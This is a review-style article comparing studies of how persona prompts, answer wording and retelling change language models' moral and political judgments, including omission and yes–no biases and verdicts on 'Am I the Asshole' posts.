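Costa and colleagues name Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible model in their introduction, but GPT-4o Mini in a later passage and in the table. The two models differ by 0.004 points, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04, so the data don't show which is less susceptible.

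Robustness, R, measures whether a model gives the same rating when it receives exactly the same prompt again. Costa and colleagues used one wording per item, one instruction and one rating scale, so they didn't test whether ratings stay the same when the prompt is rephrased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest R, about 108, which means that its ten replies to the same prompt were almost always identical. It could still give a different rating, just as consistently, if an item were reworded. R also depends heavily on temperature, and at temperature zero it becomes infinite for every model.

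A model's family, such as Claude or Grok, explains 96% of the variance in the logarithm of R. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness is determined by post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. But models in the same family usually also share data from pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the family pattern doesn't show which stage is responsible.

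They attribute susceptibility to pre-training because it varies little between models and shows no family pattern. But model family explains 54% of the variance in susceptibility. Randomly grouping the 15 models into six families would explain about 36% on average, so there are too few models to tell whether a family pattern exists. Lee and colleagues suspect that both pre-training and post-training help determine a model's views on harm and fairness. Neither team compared the same model before and after post-training, which is necessary to answer the question.

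### Which judgments the characters moved

Costa and colleagues picked three characters whose profiles differ sharply from the default. The table shows their scores averaged over all 15 models, with the default leaning for comparison. The last column shows the models' average susceptibility for each foundation.

| Foundation | No persona | Christmas traditionalist | Galatasaray fan | Sceptical statistician | Spread across all 100 |
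|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.11 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 2.91 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.61 | 4.66 | 3.51 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 3.96 | 4.74 | 1.63 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 4.58 | 3.18 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 4.40 | 3.03 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The traditionalist's description mentions only a belief that Christmas belongs in December, yet the average purity score rises from 1.95 to 4.40. The statistician's description mentions only caution about misreading the results of one family of statistical techniques, yet the loyalty, authority and purity scores all drop by about a point. In both cases, the models inferred a broader moral outlook from one detail. Costa and colleagues collected no human answers, so the study can't show whether real statisticians or real defenders of a December Christmas hold such views.

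Judgments about harm and fairness changed least, as in Lee and colleagues' results, although the two studies used different personas and had only one model, GPT-4o, in common. In this study, the pattern holds for 13 of the 15 models. The exceptions are GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which the personas changed answers about harm more than answers about authority.

Lee and colleagues don't establish why, but they suggest that both the pre-training text and the later training on human preferences favour these values. The limits of the scale could also explain the pattern. Without a persona, the models average 4.41 out of 5 on fairness, so a persona can raise that score by at most 0.59 points. Purity starts at 1.95 and can move substantially in either direction. A model that held to fairness no more firmly than to other values would show the same pattern if its default score were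 near the top of the scale. Testing questions with default scores near the middle would distinguish the two explanations.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they use different measures. Lee and colleagues count how many answers share an option, while Costa and colleagues measure how far ratings lie from their average. The same answers can look rigid on the first measure and flexible on the second. For example, if 60% of the answers are 4, 28% are 5, 8% are 3 and 4% are 2, the Inertia Index is 0.45 and the top two options take 88%, close to what Lee and colleagues report for harm. The standard deviation is 0.71 points, above the 0.63 that Costa and colleagues' models average on harm.

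The comparison is inexact because Lee and colleagues' distributions include chance variation between replies and differences between items. Costa and colleagues' measure leaves out the differences between items and, by averaging ten replies, most of the chance variation. The personas in Lee and colleagues' data must therefore account for less than the full 0.71. Lee and colleagues' demographic personas probably did move answers less than the characters did, but neither study measured by how much.

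Lee and colleagues' prompt lists more than ten demographic facts, none of which states a moral view. These facts can give conflicting cues, as with the rich but barely schooled farmer from Macao. Costa and colleagues give one line that usually names a job, a hobby or a loyalty. The model then has a single cue and nothing to contradict it, which may be why a remark about Christmas changes its judgments so much.

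The two studies also tested mostly different models, and the effect of that difference cannot be isolated because each team used its own personas. GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. Its answers were the second most concentrated of the seven models in Lee and colleagues' data, and its susceptibility is near the middle of Costa and colleagues' list. Neither team ran it on both sets of personas, which would show how much the type of persona matters.

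### The same personas on two questionnaires

A third study held the personas and models fixed and changed the questionnaire. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, political ideology, hobbies and levels of personality traits. They sampled 2,000 combinations and kept the 1,144 that were complete and consistent. Eight open or role-play models then answered a 44-item personality questionnaire and rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale.

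The personas had enormous effects on personality, with models exaggerating a trait when the prompt named it. Xiao and colleagues compared personas assigned a high level of a trait with personas assigned a low level, and divided the gap in their scores by the spread within each group. This ratio was between 7.7 and 13.7 in five of the eight models, and a ratio of 2 counts as huge in personality research.

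The same personas had much less effect on the ethical scenarios, where a persona's political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance in ratings, depending on the model. With 1,144 personas, a label that had no effect on the answers would still explain about 0.35% by chance if it had five categories, and about 0.5% if it had seven. The result is therefore consistent with ideology having no effect. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings of these scenarios, and real conservatives and liberals may judge many of them alike.

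This contrast supports the view that how closely a persona relates to the question matters more than the model's age. The personality traits in these prompts worked like the ADHD symptoms in Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, but a political ideology is little help in judging a scenario about a promise between friends, for example, even if the ideology might seem morally loaded.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how many of the five options a model effectively used, by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares of the options. The result is 1 when the model gives the same rating under every persona and 5 when all ratings are equally common. On the ethical scenarios, the averages ranged from 1.20 for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to 4.27 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on literary characters. A value of 1.20 results when a model gives one rating under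 about 91% of the personas and a second rating under the rest. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating under all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 scenarios.

CoSER-Llama-8B gives a wide range of answers, but this is not necessarily a persona effect, since a model that answered at random would use all five options. Before the extra training, the same Llama model used 2.99 options on average, and ideology explained 0.4% of the variance. After the training, it used 4.27 options and ideology explained 0.3%. The training made the moral answers more varied without tying them more closely to the personas' politics.

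## Which persona attributes change judgments most

Averages over many random personas hide large differences between attributes. In a smaller analysis, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of religion, ethnic group and sex separately. They used 25,630 answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Cohere's Command-R+.

### Religion, ethnic group and sex

Lee and colleagues expressed each effect as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups (the pooled standard deviation). Xiao and colleagues computed a similar ratio for personality traits. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On tradition, Orthodox personas averaged 4.32 on the six-point scale and non-religious personas averaged 2.48. This gap of 1.84 points gives a d of 1.42, since the pooled standard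 deviation is about 1.3 points. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a random answer from an Orthodox persona is higher than one from a non-religious persona about 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a d of 0.32 and 50% for no effect.

| Value | Religion | Ethnic group | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.42 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Stimulation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Conformity | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
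| Universalism | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Power | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Universalism, a concern for all people and for nature, is the value closest to harm and fairness in the other questionnaire. It changed little under any of the three attributes. Sex had no effect above 0.17 on any value.

Each figure in the table is the largest gap between any two groups. This tends to make religion's effect look larger than that of sex, because eight religious categories allow 28 comparisons and two sexes allow only one. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a largest gap of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 among eight categories. Religion's effect on power may be noise, but its effect on tradition is too large to be explained by chance.

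The tradition effect comes mostly from whether the persona has a religion at all. Protestant personas scored lowest of the seven religious groups, at 3.76, which is 1.28 points above the non-religious personas. The largest gap between two religions is 0.56 points (d of about 0.4). One tradition item measures how important it is to honour the traditional practices of one's culture, and a persona's religion bears directly on that. Lee and colleagues warn that the models may partly be reproducing stereotypes, such as the idea that Orthodox believers are traditional. They also left age, income, education and country out of their analysis, so it can't rank all the demographic attributes in their prompt.

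### Six attributes in everyday quarrels

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared more attributes on a more concrete task. It used 131 quarrels from the "Am I the Asshole" forum, all from posts where equal numbers of people had blamed the writer and the other party. It also sampled 500 personas, each combining an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a personality. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3) rated each quarrel from 1 (the writer is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other party is strongly to blame). Since the human judges split evenly, their average is 3.

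Political ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the writer least and authoritarian-right personas the most. Open and agreeable personas were more lenient, and conscientious ones were harsher. Age, gender and country had weaker effects. Older personas were slightly harsher than younger ones, and male personas were harsher than female ones. Social class had no statistically significant effect.

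In GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, every group of personas averaged below 3, so the personas changed how much the models blamed the writer but not whom they blamed on average. Individual personas still reached conflicting verdicts on the same quarrel. Qwen3 blamed the other party more often. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two possible judgments in the prompt, Llama's average moved from below 3 to above it, rising from 2.71 to 3.05.

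The statistical tests show which differences exist but not how large they are. If all 500 personas judged all 131 quarrels, each model produced 65,500 ratings, and a gap of 0.05 points between two ideologies would be statistically significant. Ideology can therefore be among the strongest of the six attributes and still explain very little of the variance, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' ethical scenarios. The large number of ratings also makes the finding on social class informative, because even a small effect would probably have been detected.

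The prompts also made some attributes more likely to affect judgments than others. Social class was a two-word label, while each personality had a paragraph of description. The paragraph for high openness describes the person's views as liberal, and the one for low openness describes them as tending to be conservative. A person low in agreeableness is described as immoral and selfish, and one high in agreeableness as "a moral compass". Part of the personality effect therefore comes from the politics and morals stated in the prompts. The prompts also instructed the models to reflect all six attributes in their judgments, which probably made the effects larger than in ordinary role-play.

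The persona's side in the dispute affected judgments more than its attributes did. Liu and colleagues also ran a test with 100 personas in which they told the model to imagine being either the writer or the other party instead of an outside observer. GPT-4o's average was 3.30 as the writer and 1.82 as the opponent, and Llama's averages were 3.83 and 2.28. Switching sides moved each average by about 1.5 points and across the midpoint, which no attribute did in either model.

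### Political personas on the Moral Machine

Real people's answers are available for the Moral Machine, so Kim and colleagues could check whether a persona effect is as large as the difference between the people described. They compared the two personas in each contrasting pair, such as conservative and progressive, on the nine scores for whom the car spares and whether it acts. If a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>9</sub> are the scores of one persona and b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>9</sub> those of the other, the distance between them is

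D = √[(a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (a<sub>9</sub> − b<sub>9</sub>)²]

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. That distance could mean that their shares of choices differed by 8 percentage points on every dimension, or by 24 points on a single one. They differed most clearly on social status, where the conservative persona tended to save people of high status and the progressive persona people of low status.

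Human conservatives and progressives differed only slightly. The largest distances among humans were between age groups and between men and women. No human group reversed the overall preference on any dimension.

The political personas stand out most clearly in GPT-4o because its other personas changed its choices much less. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also showed large political distances, but they were less stable than GPT-4o under every other attribute. Llama 2's distance is particularly weak evidence because, as a conservative, it gave a valid answer to only 7% of the scenarios, compared with 93% without a persona. With so few answers, chance alone could put its conservative and progressive personas a few tenths apart. GPT-4o answered more than 92% of the scenarios under both political personas, so its distance is very unlikely to be chance.

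An effect much larger than the one in humans suggests that the model is caricaturing the groups. The model has presumably learned that progressives sympathise with people of low status, and it applies this to a choice on which real progressives and conservatives mostly agree. Someone who used GPT-4o to simulate both groups would find a partisan divide that does not appear in the human data. Simulating more respondents would not correct this, because the error is in the same direction each time.

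Kim and colleagues also measured how far each persona's judgments were from those of the group it described. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 from the average of all participants. With the progressive persona, it was 1.16 from real progressives, the worst match of its 14 personas. For GPT-3.5, however, 13 of the 14 personas, all but the conservative one, were closer to the groups they described than the model without a persona was to participants overall.

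The human gap may be somewhat too small for a fair comparison. Participants placed themselves on a sliding political scale, many near the middle, while the prompt describes the persona only as "a conservative person" or "a progressive person". Committed partisans might differ more than the survey groups.

### Political labels on the Political Compass Test

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a political label at a much larger scale. They took 200,000 short synthetic personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker, and had seven open models answer the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test as each persona. They then repeated the test with the label "right-authoritarian" added to every persona, and again with "left-libertarian" instead. Across the three runs, the models gave more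 than 260 million answers.

Without a label, most personas scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. A typical persona was between 0.8 and 1.6 points from its model's average position, on axes that each run from −10 to 10. The table shows how far adding a label moved the average. Positive numbers mean a shift towards the economic right or towards authoritarian views.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
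|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. In the three largest models, the combined shift across both axes was more than 8.5 points, several times the typical difference between unlabelled personas. A small additional test with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern.

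The left-libertarian label had smaller effects in most models, probably because the models already leaned that way. In three of the small models, it moved the economic score to the right. Bernardelle and colleagues don't establish why, but these models may have responded to "libertarian" in its American sense, which implies support for free markets.

The study also reports the shifts as Cohen's d, with values as high as 5.71. These aren't comparable with the 1.42 for religion, because Lee and colleagues divided by the spread of single answers, while Bernardelle and colleagues divided by the spread of whole-test scores, which combine 62 answers and so vary much less. If a model's personas score almost alike, even a modest shift gives a large d. Qwen2.5 7B's shift of 2.83 points under the left-libertarian label gives a d of 3.94, while Llama 3.1 70B's larger economic shift of 4.67 points under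 the right-authoritarian label gives 2.88.

A prompt that names a political position partly supplies the answer, because "right" and "authoritarian" are the two directions in which the test scores its answers. A model can work out that an authoritarian would disagree that all authority should be questioned without knowing anything about the athletics coach. The result therefore shows that the model understands the label and can apply it consistently, as with the ADHD personas on the ADHD questionnaire, but not that it knows how people on the authoritarian right actually answer.

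A persona's income or age doesn't indicate an answer in the same way. Among real people, these attributes are often only weakly related to a particular moral judgment, so a small effect may be correct. The Moral Machine is an intermediate case, because "progressive" doesn't specify an answer about a car with failed brakes. GPT-4o had to infer how the label related to social status, and it exaggerated the relationship.

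### Stated values in conversation

Stating a persona's values in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model will express them when it has to do more than choose an option. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built a simulated society of about 1,200 personas based on World Values Survey respondents. The prompt gave each persona's demographic details and its position on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The personas then discussed topics such as irrigation limits for farmers, in replies of at most 30 words.

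Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each persona's first two conversations and judged which values the persona had expressed. The strict criterion required at least a leaning towards the assigned values, and the lenient one also accepted a balanced position. Atif and colleagues repeated the test on 82 personas with the demographic details removed and the values kept.

| Model | Full persona, strict | Full persona, lenient | Values only, strict |
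|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 39.0% |

Under the strict criterion, fewer than half of the full personas showed their assigned values at the start, before long discussions could have changed them. These percentages are rough. On 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two conversations also contain only about ten short replies per persona, and a discussion of attendance rules in shops may give a traditional persona little reason to mention religion or family. Some personas may therefore have failed because they had no occasion to express their values.

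The instruction about how to argue had a large effect. Atif and colleagues randomly assigned each persona a communication style, and a persuasive style multiplied the odds of failing to show the assigned values by about 3.3 in Gemini and Gemma and by 5 in GPT-4o. If half of the personas would otherwise fail, multiplying the odds by five raises the failure rate to about 83%. Atif and colleagues suggest that the instruction to persuade competes with the assigned values because the model uses arguments that are generally effective and socially acceptable.

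Removing the demographic details raised GPT-4o's rate by 27 percentage points and Gemini's by 24, although the prompt still stated the same kind of values. The models may infer values from a persona's age, country or religion that conflict with the stated ones. But part of the gain could come from a difference between the samples. The 82 personas covered every combination of values equally, while the full sample had many more personas in the middle of both dimensions, whose positions are harder to express clearly.

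## Changes in the wording of moral questions

Studies of persona attributes change the person described and keep the question the same. Other studies test how much a model's judgment depends on the question. They usually assign no persona, and they change how the prompt presents a situation without changing the situation or its possible outcomes. Some of these changes give no moral reason to answer differently. Others alter something that may reasonably matter, such as whose decision leads to a death, so a model that changes its verdict in response isn't necessarily inconsistent.

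### One dilemma in four forms

A yes-or-no question links each outcome to an answer word. It usually links one outcome to acting and the other to doing nothing, too. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) reverse the second link in a dilemma about a severely injured deer. In one version, a friend waits for your instruction to euthanise the deer, and in the other, the friend will do it unless you step in. The first two rows of the table give their questions. The last two, which are not part of their study, reverse the answer words as well.

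| What happens by default | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend waits | Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | You act, and the deer dies quickly | You do nothing, and the deer goes on suffering |
| The friend goes ahead | Will you stop your friend? | You act, and the deer goes on suffering | You do nothing, and the deer dies quickly |
| The friend waits | Will you hold back from giving the instruction? | You do nothing, and the deer goes on suffering | You act, and the deer dies quickly |
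| The friend goes ahead | Will you let your friend continue? | You do nothing, and the deer dies quickly | You act, and the deer goes on suffering |

Someone who wants the deer to die quickly answers yes, no, no, yes. Someone with omission bias, who always prefers to do nothing, answers no, no, yes, yes. Someone who favors the word "no" whatever it means, which is one form of yes–no bias, answers no all four times. The first two questions alone can't separate omission bias from a preference for "no", because both lead to "no" on each question.

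Swapping the answer words leaves the moral choice the same, since holding back and not giving the instruction are the same thing. Whether changing the default outcome also leaves it the same is more debatable. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they could consistently refuse to order the deer's death and also refuse to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. Whether omission bias is an error therefore depends on whether they are right, but yes–no bias cannot be defended in this way.

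### Four studies of chatbots and people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, measured both biases. Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen set the greater good against a moral rule, and nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the self-interest dilemmas. In the moral rule dilemmas, they endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain it.

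The second study in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* had 474 new participants and reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The omission bias appeared again. Most models, with the exception of GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reversed. People didn't show this tendency.

The third study repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether to leave the meeting to help. In another, it is whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself, because the first answer means staying and the second means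 leaving.

404 Media reported a gap of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" in people's answers, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models' answers. If the gap measures how much support for a course of action changes with the answer word, the largest one could turn 67% support into 33%. Whether an option required action had an even larger effect on the models. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

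In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases come from. The chatbot version, which Meta had post-trained, showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The work on models' moral foundations lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison. The comparison traces the biases to chatbot training in one model family, but it doesn't identify which part of that training causes them.

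### Omission bias in a larger set of dilemmas

Thirteen moral dilemmas are too few to compare models precisely, so Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger benchmark, OMIT. They started from 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice, a collection of short dilemmas with two options each. A language model rewrote each scenario in the two forms of the deer example, which produced 657 usable pairs.

Lee, Song and colleagues then used persona prompts to pick the hardest cases. Five personas, each representing a school of moral philosophy such as utilitarianism or care ethics, answered both forms of every scenario. The team kept a scenario only if at least one persona favoured the same outcome in both forms and another persona favoured the opposite outcome in both. This left 218 scenarios, which they put to eight models without any persona.

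| Model | "No" to both forms | "Yes" to both forms | Same outcome in both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

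Lee, Song and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias. Because the prompts reverse which outcome follows from doing nothing, a preference for either outcome can't produce this pattern. But "no" means doing nothing in every OMIT question, so a bias toward the word "no" would produce the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the opposite pattern and may be biased toward acting or toward the word "yes". The design can't separate the two kinds of bias, so the rates in the first column are best read as their combined effect.

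The average rate is also high partly because of how the scenarios were selected. Across the eight models, it was about 30% on the 218 chosen scenarios but 17% on a random sample of all 657. The larger model in each family had a lower rate than the smaller one, with the steepest drop in Llama, from 49% to 11%. But newer models aren't clearly better, since Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, did at least as well as the much newer Qwen3.5 27B.

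Prompts that encouraged models to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced the omission rate and made the models choose the same outcome more often. Lee, Song and colleagues warn that the omission rate can also fall because models answer "yes" to both questions more often, which replaces one inconsistency with another.

### What the bias toward "no" consists of

When a model answers "no" to both of two opposite questions, it may be avoiding the word "yes", choosing the option in a particular place in the list, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations with 1.35 million requests to ten recent models. Huang tested the models at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations, on 20 established dilemmas. The main results cover 18 of these, because two dilemmas about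 animals triggered refusals.

In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a rule or causes harm to produce the greater overall benefit, and the other follows the rule. Huang first estimated the model's stance without yes-or-no questions, by having it rate both courses in 24 conditions that varied the numerical scale, the wording and whether high numbers meant approval. The stance is the difference between the two average ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. These estimates were fairly consistent, with a typical spread of 0.14 across equivalent forms.

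Huang then asked whether the model approves of the beneficial course and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let p<sub>yes</sub> be the probability that the model endorses that course when "yes" expresses the endorsement, and p<sub>no</sub> the probability when "no" does. The bias is

d = p<sub>yes</sub> − p<sub>no</sub>

A model with a settled view has a d of zero, because it endorses the course of action equally often whether that means answering "yes" or "no". A negative d indicates a bias toward "no". Huang measured d once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The average of the two values is the effect of the answer word, and half their difference is the effect of its position.

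For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, with −0.70 due to the word and −0.21 due to its position. By the definition of d, the model answered "yes" to only about 5% of these questions, counting "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" together. With "no" printed first, the same calculation gives about 25%. These numbers are less certain than most in the study because some of Sonnet's replies could not be decoded.

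A neutral respondent could honestly answer "no" to both questions, since not approving of something is different from opposing it. Huang treats the two questions as opposites and acknowledges that this is an assumption. But the models were rarely neutral when they could answer in their own words. Two other models read 23,035 free-text decisions from 21 of the configurations, and both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. Across the dilemmas, these choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. The many "no" answers therefore seem to come from the format rather than a lack of opinion.

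To test whether models also favour affirming a proposition, whatever word expresses it, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Across prompts, each label stood for the affirmative answer half the time and appeared first half the time. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference for affirming or rejecting (+0.04), so its bias was towards particular words and positions. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, had little bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions (d = −0.08) but favoured the affirmative answer by +0.42 when the labels were A and B. With other labels, this preference ranged from +0.16 to +0.42.

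Huang concludes that an audit using only yes-or-no questions would rank Luna among the best models and miss its largest bias. But "yes" is always the affirmative answer to a yes-or-no question, so a preference for affirming should show up there too. Either Luna also has a bias against the word "yes" that cancels this preference, or the preference arises mainly with neutral labels. In both cases, Luna gives fairly balanced answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions, but the preference matters when an application offers labelled choices.

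Bias in the answer word also depends on how close the model is to indifference. Huang models each probability as

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)]

where θ is the model's stance, m is the size of the push from the wording and s measures how gradually the model moves from rejection to endorsement. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. At a stance of zero, the two wordings give 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. At a stance of 0.8, they give 99% and 95%. A set of easy dilemmas would therefore make a suggestible model look stable. Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias for this reason, since only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a small word bias even though 17 of the 18 were close calls, which is much better evidence of stability, though it still favoured the affirmative answer with neutral labels.

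Newer models were not consistently less biased, and all 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias. Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at its maximum reasoning setting, but without reasoning it was affected by the word, the position and the label. Longer reasoning reduced the total yes–no bias of Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70 and that of Opus 5 by 0.28. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word. Even when asked to reason, Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning on 96.5% of requests.

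### Retelling the same quarrel

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice describe the situation in their own words, so the model's judgment must also hold up across different ways of telling it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva tested whether it does, using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post, and four other models judged them. The researchers counted how often a model's verdict on an altered version differed from its most common verdict in three runs on the original.

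Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Changes of point of view retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Persuasion cues added a sentence, such as one saying that most people thought the writer had overreacted. The table also includes changes to the instructions. Its second column shows how often three runs on the unaltered post disagreed.

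| Model | Three runs disagreed | Surface edit | Persuasion cue | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

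Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts no more than chance does, because the average flip rate of 7.5% lies within the 4% to 13% range of disagreement between runs. But that range overstates the effect of chance, because the second column counts a post if any of three runs differs, while a flip after an edit involves only one new run. A single run would differ from the majority at roughly a third to two-thirds of the rate in that column, or about 1% to 3% of the time for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's flip rate after surface edits was well above this, at 7.3%, so some of the edits did change its verdicts. Chance alone could still explain DeepSeek's result.

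Changing the point of view mattered much more, flipping 24.3% of verdicts on average. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%, and retelling it in the first person flipped 21.3%. Models then blamed one party less often, and blamed both or neither more often. Retelling keeps the facts of the quarrel the same, and two reviewers agreed that the conflict had survived rewriting in all 100 examples they checked. But the third-person version also removes the writer's voice, which may show remorse or defensiveness. A person might judge a friend's confession differently from a stranger's account of the same events. The size of the effect is still a problem for anyone who reads the verdict as a judgment of the events alone.

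Persuasion cues can contain morally relevant information. A writer's admission of having reacted this way before is evidence about the writer, and may justify more blame. Adding that other people blamed the writer raised the share of verdicts against the writer by 4.3 percentage points. A claim of innocence, intended to reduce blame, raised that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. When the line "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

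On average, added cues about who was at fault flipped 10.8% of verdicts, less than half as many as changing the story's point of view.

### Changing the instructions instead of the story

The last two columns of the table cover changes with no moral information. In one, the model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict rather than after. In the other, the same instructions appear in the system prompt, the part of the input that a developer sets before the user's message. Each change flipped about 23% of verdicts on average.

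The figures for instructions come from a smaller sample than those for the story: 100 unaltered posts, 25 for each of the four verdicts that GPT-4.1 had originally given. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the hardest to flip, while verdicts that blamed everyone or nobody were the easiest. The sample therefore has a much larger share of easily flipped verdicts than the full collection. This weakens the claim that instructions change verdicts more than any rewriting of the story, though the flips are real.

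GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, the highest rate of the four models, but moving the instructions flipped 39% of its verdicts in the smaller sample. Claude 3.7 was slightly less consistent across repeats but changed only 11% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved. Costa and colleagues measured robustness by repeating identical prompts, but GPT-4.1's results show that this can't replace testing different prompts.

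A further version gave the model the post with no instructions. Another model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and 55% differed from the original verdict. Blame for the writer alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. Part of this difference comes from the sorting, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample of these replies. They agreed on 89% when they judged only whether the reply blamed the writer. A reply that offers comfort and practical advice also doesn't contradict the verdict the model gave when asked to judge. Still, someone who confides in a chatbot will hear much less blame than the same model assigns when a researcher asks for a verdict.

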